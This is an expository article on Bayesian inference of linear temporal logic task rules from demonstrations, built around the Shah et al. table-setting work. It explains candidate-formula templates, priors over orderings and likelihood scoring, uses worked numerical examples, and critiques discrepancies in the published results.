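# Bayesian inference of linear temporal logic task rules from demonstrations, sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo

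## The problem: which rules did the demonstrator follow?

Bayesian specification inference works out the rules of a task from a few recorded demonstrations. The usual example is setting a dinner table. A motion-capture system records several people laying the table, and a robot has to learn from the recordings what counts as a correctly laid table. The people had to put the plate down before the bowl, because the bowl stands on the plate, but they put the fork down before the spoon out of habit. The recordings don't indicate which of these orderings the task requires.

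Ankit Shah, Pritish Kamath, Shen Li and Julie Shah, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the method at NeurIPS in 2018 in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. They note that an apprentice can often tell whether someone has done a job properly long before being able to do it, and their method aims to learn that ability to judge rather than the skill itself. Tenenbaum's research on Bayesian concept learning, from 1999 and 2000, supplied the idea that a learner with few examples should spread its belief over all the concepts that fit them. In software engineering, *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) had catalogued the forms that requirements on programs usually take. Shah and his co-authors built their rules from three of those forms: something always holds, something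 eventually happens, and one thing happens before another.

### Many rules fit the same demonstrations

A demonstration is one recorded execution of the task. Suppose three people each put down a plate, then a bowl, then a fork, and keep their wrists away from the centrepiece. Seven simple statements are true of all three demonstrations. Three are that the plate, the bowl and the fork each reach their places. Another three are that the plate precedes the bowl, the bowl precedes the fork, and the plate precedes the fork. The last is that the wrists stay clear throughout. Any selection from the seven, joined by "and", is a possible set of rules that fits all three demonstrations, and there are 2⁷ = 128 selections. Some selections are equivalent. For example, adding "plate before fork" to "plate before bowl" and "bowl before fork" changes nothing, because those two already imply it. Removing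 duplicates leaves 56 distinct sets of rules, ranging from the empty set, which allows anything, to one that fixes the whole sequence. If a fourth person places the fork first, then the plate and the bowl, still keeping clear of the centrepiece, the plate and the bowl no longer precede the fork in every demonstration, and 24 sets of rules remain.

A method that returns a single formula needs a way to break this tie. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, follow a common approach and look for the smallest formula that classifies the examples correctly, up to a permitted share of errors. This is sensible in their setting because they also have negative examples, which rule out formulas that are too permissive. With only good demonstrations, the smallest formula would be a single statement that happens to be true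 at the start of every recording, such as "the wrists are clear", which would be useless as a description of the task. Choosing the longest formula that fits is also a poor solution, because it turns every shared habit into a rule.

The 2018 method avoids the choice by giving each candidate formula a probability. A later journal version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023), names this ambiguity as one of two main difficulties in learning rules from demonstrations, the other being the number of possible formulas. It notes that longer and more numerous demonstrations reduce the ambiguity but may not be available. The distribution also gives the robot a degree of confidence when it judges a new execution, equal to the total probability of the formulas that the execution satisfies.

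### From recordings to traces

The state is everything the recording captures at one instant. For the table, it consists of the positions of each dinner piece and of the demonstrator's two wrists. A proposition is a statement about the current state that is true or false, such as "the plate is in its place". The labelling function f takes a state x and returns the truth values of all the propositions, α = f(x). For the plate, it checks whether the measured position falls within a tolerance region around the correct one. Applying f at every time step turns the demonstration into a trace, the sequence of these truth values over time.

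Here is a short invented trace with five propositions. *Clear* means that both wrists are away from the centrepiece. *Plate*, *Bowl* and *Spoon* each mean that the named piece is in its place, and *Dessert* means that the menu includes a dessert.

| Proposition | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | true | true | true | true |
| Plate | false | true | true | true |
| Bowl | false | false | true | true |
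| Spoon | false | false | false | false |
| Dessert | false | false | false | false |

The inference uses only the trace. If no proposition records how fast the person moved, or with which hand, the method cannot discover a rule about it. Shah and colleagues assume that the user supplies both the propositions and the labelling function. This helps the method substantially, because whoever lists the propositions has already decided which features of the scene might matter.

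### The language of the rules

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) and with operators that refer to time. A formula has a truth value at every step of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at step 0. Four symbols are enough for the rules in question, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

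- G φ, "always φ", is true at a step if φ is true there and at every later step. On the trace above, G Clear is true at step 0. G Plate is false at step 0, when the plate is not yet down, and true from step 1 on.
- F φ, "eventually φ", is true at a step if φ is true there or at some later step. F Bowl is true at step 0, thanks to step 2. F Spoon is false.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true at a step if ψ is true there or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that point. The rule "plate before bowl" is ¬Bowl U Plate. It holds on this trace, since the plate arrives at step 1 and the bowl is absent at step 0. The reverse rule, ¬Plate U Bowl, fails: the bowl arrives only at step 2, and by then the plate has been down for a step.
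- φ → ψ, "if φ then ψ", is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. Dessert → F Spoon holds here although nobody placed a spoon, because there is no dessert. Had *Dessert* been true at step 0, the same trace would break the rule.

LTL also has an operator X, "at the next step", which the table rules do not need.

Pnueli's original logic concerns infinite sequences, but a demonstration ends, so the definitions above are the standard ones for finite traces, from De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). They differ from everyday English in a few places. F Bowl is satisfied even if someone puts the bowl down and later takes it away. The formula F G Bowl requires the bowl to be there at the end, since De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it is equivalent to "the bowl is in place at the last step". ¬Bowl U Plate requires the demonstrator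 to place the plate at some point, but not the bowl.

Both papers by Shah and his co-authors print a slightly different definition of U, in which ψ has to be true at a strictly later step and φ still has to be true at that step. All the results on the example trace are the same under both definitions. The definitions give different results if the plate and bowl arrive within the same time step, because this satisfies ¬Bowl U Plate under the standard definition but violates it under the printed one. The results also differ if the plate is in place from the start and the bowl follows at the next step. The difference has no effect when a person starts from an empty table and places one piece at a time, and the recording is fine enough to separate the placements.

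### Why the finished table is not enough

The rule ¬Bowl U Plate requires that the bowl not be placed until the plate is. A person who puts the bowl down first and then slides the plate under it breaks this rule, but ends up with the same table as a person who follows it. It is therefore impossible to tell from the finished table whether the rule was kept.

This matters because much of the research on learning from demonstrations describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, and a reward function that assigns a number to the current state. A reward for the finished table clearly cannot express the ordering. A reward at every step can do better. If pieces never move once they are down, a penalty on the state "bowl in place, plate missing" catches exactly the executions that break the rule. It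 stops working when people pick things up again, as two five-step traces show:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | nothing | plate | plate and bowl | bowl | plate and bowl |
| Second person | nothing | bowl | plate and bowl | plate | plate and bowl |

The first person lays the plate and then the bowl, briefly lifts the plate out, and puts it back. The second lays the bowl and then the plate, briefly lifts the bowl out, and puts it back. Only the first person follows the rule, but both traces pass through the same states the same number of times and end in the same state. Any reward function on those states therefore gives both traces the same undiscounted total. Whether having the bowl in place without the plate violates the rule depends on the history. It is harmless in the first trace, because the plate was laid earlier, but a violation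 in the second, because the plate had not yet been laid.

Tasks with this property are called non-Markov. On the poster for the 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues describe the rules of table setting as "Not Markovian in object poses". *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) similarly treats a task rule as a yes-or-no reward that depends on the whole history. An LTL formula is a compact way to write such a reward, and a person can read it and object to it.

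### Bayes' theorem for formulas

Let φ now stand for one candidate formula, a hypothesis about the complete rules of the task, and D for the set of demonstrations. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the formula once the demonstrations are in:

P(φ | D) = P(φ) · P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) · P(D | φ′)

P(φ) is the prior, the probability of the formula before seeing any demonstrations. P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these demonstrations if φ were the true rule. P(φ | D) is the posterior, the probability of the formula given the demonstrations. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate formulas φ′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The formula with the highest posterior probability is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) formula, the natural choice for a single answer. Since the denominator is the same for every candidate, comparing two candidates requires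 only their priors and likelihoods.

An example from Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, shows what the MAP formula leaves out. A robot can place a fork, a bowl and a plate, and its belief covers two formulas:

- G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), with probability 0.3
- G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl, with probability 0.7

Both formulas forbid the fork and require the bowl, but the longer one adds that the plate must come first. Every execution that satisfies the longer formula therefore satisfies the shorter one, but not vice versa (the paper's own sentence has the two reversed). A robot that kept only the shorter formula, which is the MAP formula, could put the bowl straight on the table. According to the distribution it discarded, this would have a 30% chance of breaking a rule. A robot that keeps the distribution can place the plate, then the bowl, and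 satisfy both formulas. However, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, a robot that tries to satisfy many candidate formulas at once may restrict itself more than the task demands. Here, it may place a plate that the task doesn't require.

Further demonstrations change these probabilities. Suppose the robot watches someone place the plate and then the bowl, and this demonstration is twice as probable under the longer formula as under the shorter. The main likelihood in the 2018 paper assigns this factor of two to one additional rule, because the more restrictive of two hypotheses that fit the data makes the data more probable. The weights become 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the longer formula and 0.7 for the shorter, so the longer formula's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. After a second such demonstration, the weights are 1.2 and 0.7, and the longer formula becomes the MAP formula with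 a probability of about 0.63.

Nobody in this example told the robot that the order mattered. The robot inferred the rule because no demonstration violated it, and the same calculation applies when the order is only a habit. In the 2018 table-setting data, the fork went down before the spoon, or the rule was otherwise met, in all but four of 71 demonstrations. Under one of the priors that Shah and colleagues tried, the MAP formula included "fork before spoon" as a rule of the task.

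## The candidate formulas and their prior probabilities

LTL allows infinitely many formulas, and most of them would make strange rules for a task. To have a manageable set of candidates, Shah and colleagues consider only formulas of the form

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

φ_global covers what must hold throughout, φ_eventual covers the subtasks that the demonstrator has to complete, and φ_order covers their order. A subtask is a step whose completion a single proposition can record, such as getting the plate into its place. Each part is a conjunction of clauses built from one template, and an acceptable execution satisfies every clause.

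### The three templates

| Template | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G τ | τ holds at every step | The wrists stay clear of the centrepiece |
| π_w → F ω_w | If π_w holds at the start, subtask w is complete at some step | If there is a dessert, the dessert spoon reaches its place |
| π_w1 → (¬ω_w2 U ω_w1) | If π_w1 holds at the start, w2 is not complete until w1 is | If the meal needs a plate, the bowl has to wait for it |

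Here τ is a proposition that might have to hold throughout, and ω_w is true whenever subtask w is complete. The clause about w constrains the task only if the condition proposition π_w is true at the start; otherwise the clause holds automatically. Conditions are useful for circumstances the demonstrator does not control, such as the menu.

In an ordering constraint, the condition belongs to the subtask that must come first. In the journal version, Shah and colleagues illustrate this with simulated air-combat exercises. Aircraft that attack missile sites should finish their work before other aircraft enter enemy airspace, but they can do so only if they are available at the start. Without the condition, a mission that lacked these attack aircraft could never satisfy the rule, because "φ until ψ" requires ψ to become true at some point.

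The same property of "until" makes some clauses redundant. If the meal needs a plate, "plate before bowl" already requires the demonstrator to place the plate. Adding the clause π_plate → F Plate therefore doesn't change which executions the formula accepts, but the method treats the versions with and without it as two candidates with separate probabilities.

### Why the formula lists indirect orderings

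The ordering constraints come from a precedence graph, in which the nodes are subtasks and an arrow points from one subtask to another that must follow it. The graph has no cycles, since a cycle would require a subtask to come before itself. A subtask's descendants are all the subtasks reachable from it by following arrows, and the formula contains one constraint for each pair of a subtask and one of its descendants.

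In the table task, the dinner plate must precede the small plate, which must precede the bowl. The graph has two arrows, but the formula has three constraints, because it also lists "dinner plate before bowl". This third constraint would be redundant if every meal used all three pieces, but it is needed when a meal has no small plate. The condition for "small plate before bowl" is then false, and "dinner plate before small plate" places no restriction on the bowl, so without the third constraint the demonstrator could put the bowl down before the dinner plate. Listing every pair makes the number of constraints grow quickly. A single chain of eight pieces has 7 arrows but 28 constraints.

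### Rules that the templates cannot express

Since "and" joins all the clauses, a candidate formula cannot express alternatives, such as "put out the mug or the glass". It also cannot require repetition, such as "wipe the table twice", because F ω holds as soon as the subtask has been complete once. It cannot set deadlines, because none of the templates counts steps or refers to a clock. The templates also omit response, a common form in the catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues, in which one event must follow every occurrence of another, as in "whenever something spills, wipe it up". The conditions π cannot replace it, because they are evaluated only at the start of the execution.

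A user can get around some of these limits by defining suitable propositions. For example, "the mug or the glass is in place" can be a single proposition, and if the state includes a clock or a counter, propositions can describe deadlines and repetitions. But the user must then suspect the rule in advance, which leaves less to learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the templates limit what their method can express and suggest adding other common patterns to the library. They also note that the approach would work with other formal languages, provided that the candidates are still conjunctions of templates.

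### What the user has to supply

The user must provide the propositions, the labelling function, and two lists: T, the propositions that might have to hold throughout, and Ω, the possible subtasks. The user also assigns a condition to each subtask. Inference then amounts to choosing three sets: the members of T that must always hold, the compulsory subtasks (W₁), and the pairs of subtasks that have a fixed order (W₂).

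In the dinner-table task, T contains one proposition, about the wrists and the centrepiece, and Ω contains the placement of eight pieces. Inference could not produce a rule that the fork must never be on the table, however clearly the demonstrations supported it, because "the fork is not in its place" is not in T.

The conditions are also very informative. In the table study, π_w records whether the current meal requires piece w, and its value is fixed before the demonstration begins, so the pieces each meal requires don't have to be inferred. For φ_eventual, the only thing left to infer is whether each piece must reach its place when π_w is true. The orderings are harder to learn because the user gives no comparable hint about them.

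### Learning the propositions as well

Shah and colleagues suggest, as future work, using a hierarchical Bayesian model to infer the formula and the classifiers behind its propositions together. Others have since removed parts of the assumption that these classifiers are known. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the work on temporal logic in reinforcement learning takes both the task rule and the propositions as given, and many methods drop only one of these assumptions.

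*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the converse of the table problem. The LTL task is known, and a neural network learns the labelling function from raw observations, returning probabilities over the symbols instead of definite truth values. *ILCL* (2025) falls between the two. Its basic statements compare one coordinate of the state with a number, which the method treats as a parameter of the formula. In the table example, the user would still choose to measure the distance between wrist and centrepiece, but the method would learn the minimum allowed distance from the demonstrations.

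Some methods also learn the structure of the task from raw data. *LATMOS* (2025) starts from correct demonstrations, generates incorrect ones artificially, and learns a model that tracks progress through the task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns reward machines, which are automata that track what stage a task has reached. It needs no labels or observed rewards, but it does need information about the demonstrator's policy (how it chooses actions in each state), and its examples are small grid worlds. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* also learns an automaton directly from raw experience, which can be images or other continuous data. With these methods the user doesn't have to write propositions, but the learned states have no names, so anyone checking whether the robot has learned "fork before spoon" would first have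 to work out what the states mean.

Predefined propositions are still common. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) assumes a fixed vocabulary, on the grounds that simulators and perception systems can easily supply the truth values. Fahim and colleagues also keep the vocabulary fixed, but allow for mistakes in the recorded truth values. They measure the possible error by the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which two traces differ. Allowing for such mistakes would help if a sensor occasionally misjudged whether the plate was in place, but not if the user had forgotten to define a proposition for the plate.

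### Prior probabilities for the first two parts

The prior treats the three parts as independent, so P(φ) = P(φ_global) · P(φ_eventual) · P(φ_order). A short program builds φ_global by including each candidate in T with a fixed probability p_G, and φ_eventual by including each candidate in Ω with a fixed probability p_E. Shah and colleagues set both probabilities to 0.8 in all their tests.

With eight pieces, a formula drawn from this prior contains 6.4 of the eight completion clauses on average. It contains all eight with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and none with probability 0.2⁸, or about 0.0003%. Removing one clause divides the prior probability by four, so the prior favors longer formulas. This suits a task such as table setting, where the user lists most of the pieces because they matter.

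### Three priors on order

For φ_order, the program has to draw a precedence graph. Shah and colleagues explain on their poster that the full space would be all directed acyclic graphs over the subtasks. They restrict this space in three ways, expecting a suitable restriction to lead to better inference from fewer demonstrations.

- **One linear chain** (prior 1). The program draws a random permutation of all the subtasks, and every subtask must precede all those after it. Each permutation has the same probability. This prior suits a task with a completely fixed sequence, but it cannot represent two subtasks whose order doesn't matter.
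- **Sets of linear chains** (prior 2). The program draws a random permutation and goes through it, adding each subtask to the current chain. After each subtask, it ends the chain and starts a new one with probability p_part = 0.3. Order matters within a chain but not between chains.
- **Forests** (prior 3). A forest is a set of trees, and a subtask in a tree must precede everything below it. The program again draws a permutation and inserts the subtasks one at a time. Each existing tree has a weight equal to its number of subtasks, and starting a new tree has a weight of N_new = 5. If the program picks an existing tree, it repeats the procedure among the subtasks below that tree's root.

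Suppose there are three subtasks and the permutation is fork, plate, bowl, which has probability 1/6. With sets of chains, the fork starts the first chain. The program ends this chain with probability 0.3, so the plate starts a second one, and then continues the second chain with probability 0.7, so the bowl joins the plate. The program also makes a draw after the last subtask, but this has no effect. The result is one ordering constraint, "plate before bowl", with the fork free, and this route has probability 1/6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.035. The permutation plate, bowl, fork gives the same result with the same probability, so the total is 0.07.

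With forests, the fork starts a new tree because none exists yet. For the plate, the fork's tree has weight 1 and a new tree has weight 5, so the plate starts its own tree with probability 5/6. For the bowl, the two existing trees each have weight 1 and a new tree has weight 5. The bowl joins the plate's tree with probability 1/7 and goes directly under the plate, since nothing else is there yet. Including the permutation's probability of 1/6, this route has a probability of 1/6 × 5/6 × 1/7, or about 0.02. The permutations (plate, fork, bowl) and (plate, bowl, fork) each contribute the same amount, for a total of about 0.06.

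Repeating this for every permutation and every draw gives the probability of each kind of ordering:

| Ordering of three subtasks | Constraints | Sets of chains | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 0 | 0.090 | 0.595 |
| One before another, the third free | 1 | 0.420 | 0.357 |
| One before the other two, which are free | 2 | impossible | 0.040 |
| A single sequence | 3 | 0.490 | 0.008 |
| Expected number of constraints | | 1.89 | 0.46 |

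Every linear chain is also a set of chains, and every set of chains is also a forest, so each prior covers more orderings than the one before it. But even forests exclude some fairly ordinary rules, such as one where the plate and the fork must both precede the glass but can go down in either order. In a forest, each subtask has at most one other directly above it, so if two subtasks both precede a third, one of the two must also precede the other. All three priors therefore give this rule zero probability, so its posterior probability is also zero, however many demonstrations there are.

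One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why Shah and colleagues ran a separate inference for each prior instead of combining the priors, for example by drawing from each with probability 1/3. With a combined prior, the demonstrations would shift probability towards the kind of ordering that explained them best. Keeping the priors separate means the user has to choose one, and choosing linear chains would make the true rules of the table task impossible to learn, because five of the eight pieces have no fixed order.

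### How many candidates there are

The table task has one candidate for φ_global and eight for φ_eventual, which allows 2 × 2⁸ = 512 combinations of clauses in the first two parts. Each combination can go with any ordering of the eight subtasks.

| Prior on order | Possible orderings | Candidate formulas |
|---|---|---|
| One linear chain | 40,320 | 20,643,840 |
| Sets of linear chains | 394,353 | 201,908,736 |
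| Forests | 4,782,969 | 2,448,880,128 |

There are 8! single chains. The number of sets of k chains is 8! × C(7, k − 1) / k!, because the subtasks can be lined up in 8! ways, k − 1 of the seven gaps are chosen as breaks, and the order of the chains makes no difference. Adding the results for k from 1 to 8 gives 394,353. There are (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ forests on n labelled nodes, which is 9⁷ = 4,782,969 here. This is about 1% of the 431,723,379 orderings that would be possible if any consistent set of precedence relations were allowed.

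These counts are of written formulas, many of which have the same meaning because "until" makes some clauses redundant. In a chain of eight, each of the first seven pieces has to precede another, so its completion clause adds nothing. Only the completion clauses for the last piece and the centrepiece change the meaning. This leaves 2 × 2 × 40,320 = 161,280 distinct rules out of more than 20 million written formulas.

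### Do the forests favour longer chains?

In the 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues state that prior 3, the forests, gives longer task chains more prior probability than prior 2, the sets of chains. The poster and the journal version also describe the forests as biased towards longer chains. In the journal version, Shah and colleagues use this bias to interpret several results, including the extra ordering constraints that the forests produced in the navigation tests.

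The programs as printed have the opposite tendency. For three subtasks, the expected number of ordering constraints is 1.89 with sets of chains and 0.46 with forests. The expected length of the longest chain, counting a free subtask as a chain of one, is 2.40 with sets of chains and 1.41 with forests. The gap widens with more subtasks. For the eight pieces of the table task, the expected number of constraints is about 11.3 with sets of chains and 3.2 with forests. The probability of a single sequence through all eight is about 8% with sets of chains and about one in 82 trillion with forests. This is because N_new = 5 strongly favours new trees, while with p_part = 0.3 a chain usually continues.

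A different value of N_new in the paper's program could explain the discrepancy. With N_new = 1, the forests would average 1.33 constraints for three subtasks and 8.5 for eight, still fewer than the sets of chains. For three subtasks, N_new would have to be below about 0.45 for the forests to have more. The program may instead have used p_part as the probability of continuing a chain. The sets of chains would then average 2.8 constraints for eight subtasks, slightly fewer than the forests. But for five subtasks, the number in two of the three navigation tests, the sets of chains would still average more than the forests, 1.5 against 1.3.

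Apart from the prior probability of long chains, the forests might also produce additional constraints because they offer more ways to turn a single habit into a rule. Suppose the true rules are "dinner plate, then small plate, then bowl", and people also happen to put the dinner plate down before the fork. A forest can add "dinner plate before fork" without constraining the fork further. A set of chains would have to insert the fork somewhere in the chain, which also fixes its position relative to the small plate and the bowl.

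This doesn't explain "fork before spoon", the additional rule in the MAP formula for the table task, because under both priors it can be added without any other rule. With sets of chains, adding it to the true rules multiplies the prior probability by 0.7/0.3 × 1/6 ≈ 0.39, since a break becomes a continuation and there are 5! ways to order the chains instead of 6!. With forests, the factor is 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.10, since joining the fork's tree has weight 1 instead of 5 and the fork has to come before the spoon in the permutation. The likelihood does not depend on the prior, so demonstrations that make the longer formula more probable than the true rules alone under the forests must also do so under the sets of chains.

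The published results are hard to reconcile with this. In the 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues report additional constraints for the forests and write that the sets of chains identified the true rules in all cases. The journal version claims only that the true rules were always among the five most probable formulas under the sets of chains. That would be compatible with "fork before spoon" appearing in the most probable formula.

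The original code could settle the matter, but it does not appear to be public. Shah's project page, *Bayesian Specification Inference*, doesn't link to it, nor does Shah and colleagues' page for the journal paper, and web searches turn up no repository. If the priors are implemented from the published descriptions, the forests should start with fewer ordering constraints than the sets of chains, and N_new would have to be considerably lower to produce the bias that the papers describe.

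## How a satisfied demonstration is scored

The method needs the likelihood of the demonstrations under each formula to update the prior with Bayes' theorem. Calculating this exactly would require a model of how people choose among the correct ways of doing a task, which Shah and colleagues don't have. Instead, they use a score that depends only on the formula and on whether the demonstration satisfies it. The same score works for setting a dinner table and for navigation because it uses no information about the task itself.

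Shah and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations are independent, so a formula's likelihood is the product of its scores on the individual demonstrations. The equation in the journal version has the prior inside the product, which would count the prior once per demonstration. This is probably a misprint, because they multiply only the scores in a later worked example.

### The size principle

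The main score is based on an idea from the psychology of concept learning. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes an experiment in which eight people played a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees one or more accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. After seeing only 16, people rated most numbers fairly similarly, and numbers such as 8 and 17 slightly higher. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they overwhelmingly chose the powers of two, although "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit all four examples.

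If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to be powers of two. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, but only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). If the examples are random draws from the accepted numbers, each one has a probability of 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second. Four examples are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times more probable under "powers of two". In general, for n examples X that all fit a hypothesis h,

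P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

where |h| is the number of cases that h allows. If any example doesn't fit, the probability is zero. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle: smaller hypotheses make the same data more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The formula assumes that each example is drawn uniformly at random from the cases the true rule allows. If the player had instead chosen the four numbers and the program had answered "yes" to each, the choice of numbers would not depend on the rule. The answers would then be equally probable under both hypotheses, and the size of a hypothesis would not matter.

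Tenenbaum compared his full model with two simpler ones, SIM and MIN. SIM ignores the size of a hypothesis and checks only whether it fits all the examples. MIN keeps the size principle but uses only the smallest hypothesis that fits. The full model matched people's judgments best (R² = 0.91, against 0.74 for SIM and 0.47 for MIN). MIN did well when four examples shared a simple rule, but it was too conservative after a single example. A robot that keeps only the MAP formula runs a similar risk when it has few demonstrations.

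For a task, the assumption means that the demonstrator knows the rules and chooses at random among all the executions that satisfy them. Knowledge of the rules is a reasonable assumption, since people who set a table do start from them. Random choice is doubtful because people have habits. If someone always puts the fork down before the spoon, that order is equally probable whether or not the task requires it, so seeing it again should not make a rule for that order more credible.

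### From allowed executions to clauses

To apply the size principle directly, one would need to know what share of all possible executions satisfies each formula. Shah and colleagues estimate this from the number of clauses. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of truth values, and a demonstration satisfies the formula only in the one combination where every clause is true. They follow Laplace's classical interpretation of probability, which treats outcomes as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them, and give each combination a probability of 1/2ᴺ. On this estimate, the formula allows one execution in 2ᴺ, so the likelihood of a satisfying demonstration is proportional to 2ᴺ. For two formulas that the demonstration satisfies,

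P([α] | φ₁) / P([α] | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂

where [α] is the demonstration's trace, and N₁ and N₂ count all the global, completion and ordering clauses in each formula. This is the complexity-based likelihood. Every additional clause doubles the score, as long as the demonstration satisfies it. A formula that the demonstration breaks receives the small failure score ε instead.

A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Shah and colleagues pointed out that it gives only this ratio and doesn't show how to use it in Bayes' theorem. The ratio is enough, because any factor that all the formulas share cancels from the theorem's numerator and denominator. To get the posterior, one multiplies each formula's prior by 2ᴺ for every demonstration that satisfies it, then divides by the total over all formulas.

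Shah and colleagues also consider a second score, the complexity-independent likelihood, which is an adaptation of Tenenbaum's SIM model:

P([α] | φ) = 1 − ε if the demonstration satisfies φ, and ε otherwise

Here every satisfied formula gets the same score, however many clauses it has, so demonstrations can rule out formulas but not distinguish between those that remain.

### An example with two subtasks

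The difference is easy to calculate for a task with two subtasks, a and b, and no global clause. Suppose the conditions of both subtasks are always true, and three people each do a and then b. The published settings give each completion clause a prior probability of 0.8. The prior over sets of linear chains gives "a before b" and "b before a" a probability of 0.35 each, and "no order" a probability of 0.30.

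Two choices for each completion clause and three for the order make twelve candidate formulas. The demonstrations break the four that require b first. If ε is small enough to exclude these, eight formulas remain:

| Formula | Clauses | Prior | Posterior, complexity-based | Posterior, complexity-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U a) | 3 | 0.224 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| F a ∧ F b | 2 | 0.192 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
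| F a ∧ (¬b U a) | 2 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| F b ∧ (¬b U a) | 2 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| F a | 1 | 0.048 | under 0.01 | 0.07 |
| F b | 1 | 0.048 | under 0.01 | 0.07 |
| ¬b U a | 1 | 0.014 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| No clauses | 0 | 0.012 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first formula, "both, a first", has a prior probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.224. Under the complexity-based likelihood, each demonstration multiplies the formula's weight by 2³ = 8, so after three demonstrations its weight is 0.224 × 512 = 114.7. The weights of all eight formulas add up to 135.0, so the first formula's posterior probability is 0.85. It would be 0.55 after one demonstration and above 0.99 after ten.

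Under the complexity-independent likelihood, the three demonstrations multiply all eight priors by the same factor, so each formula's posterior is its prior divided by 0.65, the sum of the eight priors. "Both, a first" has a posterior of 0.34, which a thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would not change. This is a serious weakness for a method that learns only from correct executions. In the simulated navigation tests, the complexity-based likelihood was better at recovering the complete rules.

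Under either likelihood, a fourth demonstration that does b first would exclude every formula with the false ordering "a before b". The probability of "both, in any order" would then be 0.97 under the complexity-based likelihood and 0.64 under the complexity-independent one. Because all four demonstrations completed both subtasks, the complexity-based likelihood would give a much higher probability that both are compulsory.

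### The same rule written in two ways

The first and fourth formulas in the table are satisfied by the same executions, because ¬b U a already implies F a. But "both, a first" is 32 times more probable than its shorter equivalent. A factor of 4 comes from the prior, which favours including a completion clause by 0.8 to 0.2, and a factor of 8 arises because the extra clause doubles the score for each of the three demonstrations. A fourth demonstration would increase the ratio to 64.

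This does little harm here if one adds the probabilities of equivalent formulas, which gives the two versions a combined probability of 0.88. One can also apply the size principle exactly, by counting executions. If each subtask happens at most once and never at the same time as the other, five executions are possible: neither subtask, a alone, b alone, a then b, and b then a. "Both, a first" allows one of them, "both, in any order" allows two, and the empty formula allows all five. With the same priors and three demonstrations, this calculation also gives the two equivalent versions a combined probability of 0.88, so counting clauses is a good substitute for counting executions when there are two subtasks.

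### Ordering constraints are not independent

The estimate gets worse with longer sequences, because the truth values of ordering constraints depend on each other. If three subtasks a, b and c must all be completed, the constraints "a before b", "b before c" and "a before c" have eight combinations of truth values, two of which are impossible. When the first two constraints are true, the third must be true, and when the first two are false, the third must be false. The other six combinations correspond to the six possible orders. A rule that fixes the entire sequence therefore allows one order in six, while counting clauses gives one in eight.

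With eight subtasks, a full sequence has 28 ordering constraints, so a satisfying demonstration scores 2²⁸, or about 268 million, times higher than it does under the same formula without any order. The size principle would give a factor of only 8! = 40,320, the number of possible orders of eight subtasks. Counting clauses therefore overstates the evidence from a single demonstration by a factor of about 6,700, and this error multiplies with every further demonstration.

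The effect is clearest after one demonstration. Whoever sets a table has to put the pieces down in some order, even if the order doesn't matter, so a single demonstration cannot indicate whether the task has a fixed sequence. The exact size principle respects this. Under the prior over sets of chains, if all the subtasks are compulsory, the probability that the task has a single fixed sequence is the same before and after the first demonstration. The clause count gives a very different result:

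| Subtasks | Constraints in a full sequence | Score factor from clauses | Possible orders | Prior probability of a full sequence | After one demonstration, by clause count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 49% | 56% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 24% | 63% |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 | 8% | 94% |

With eight pieces, a single demonstration is enough for the method to assign a 94% probability to the whole observed order being required. The prior over forests raises the number of demonstrations needed, but only to two. Under that prior, a particular sequence of eight is about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ times less probable than no order at all. Two demonstrations in that sequence multiply its odds by 2⁵⁶, or 7.2 × 10¹⁶, which is just enough to make it more probable than no order. With the correct factor of 40,320 per demonstration, it would take four.

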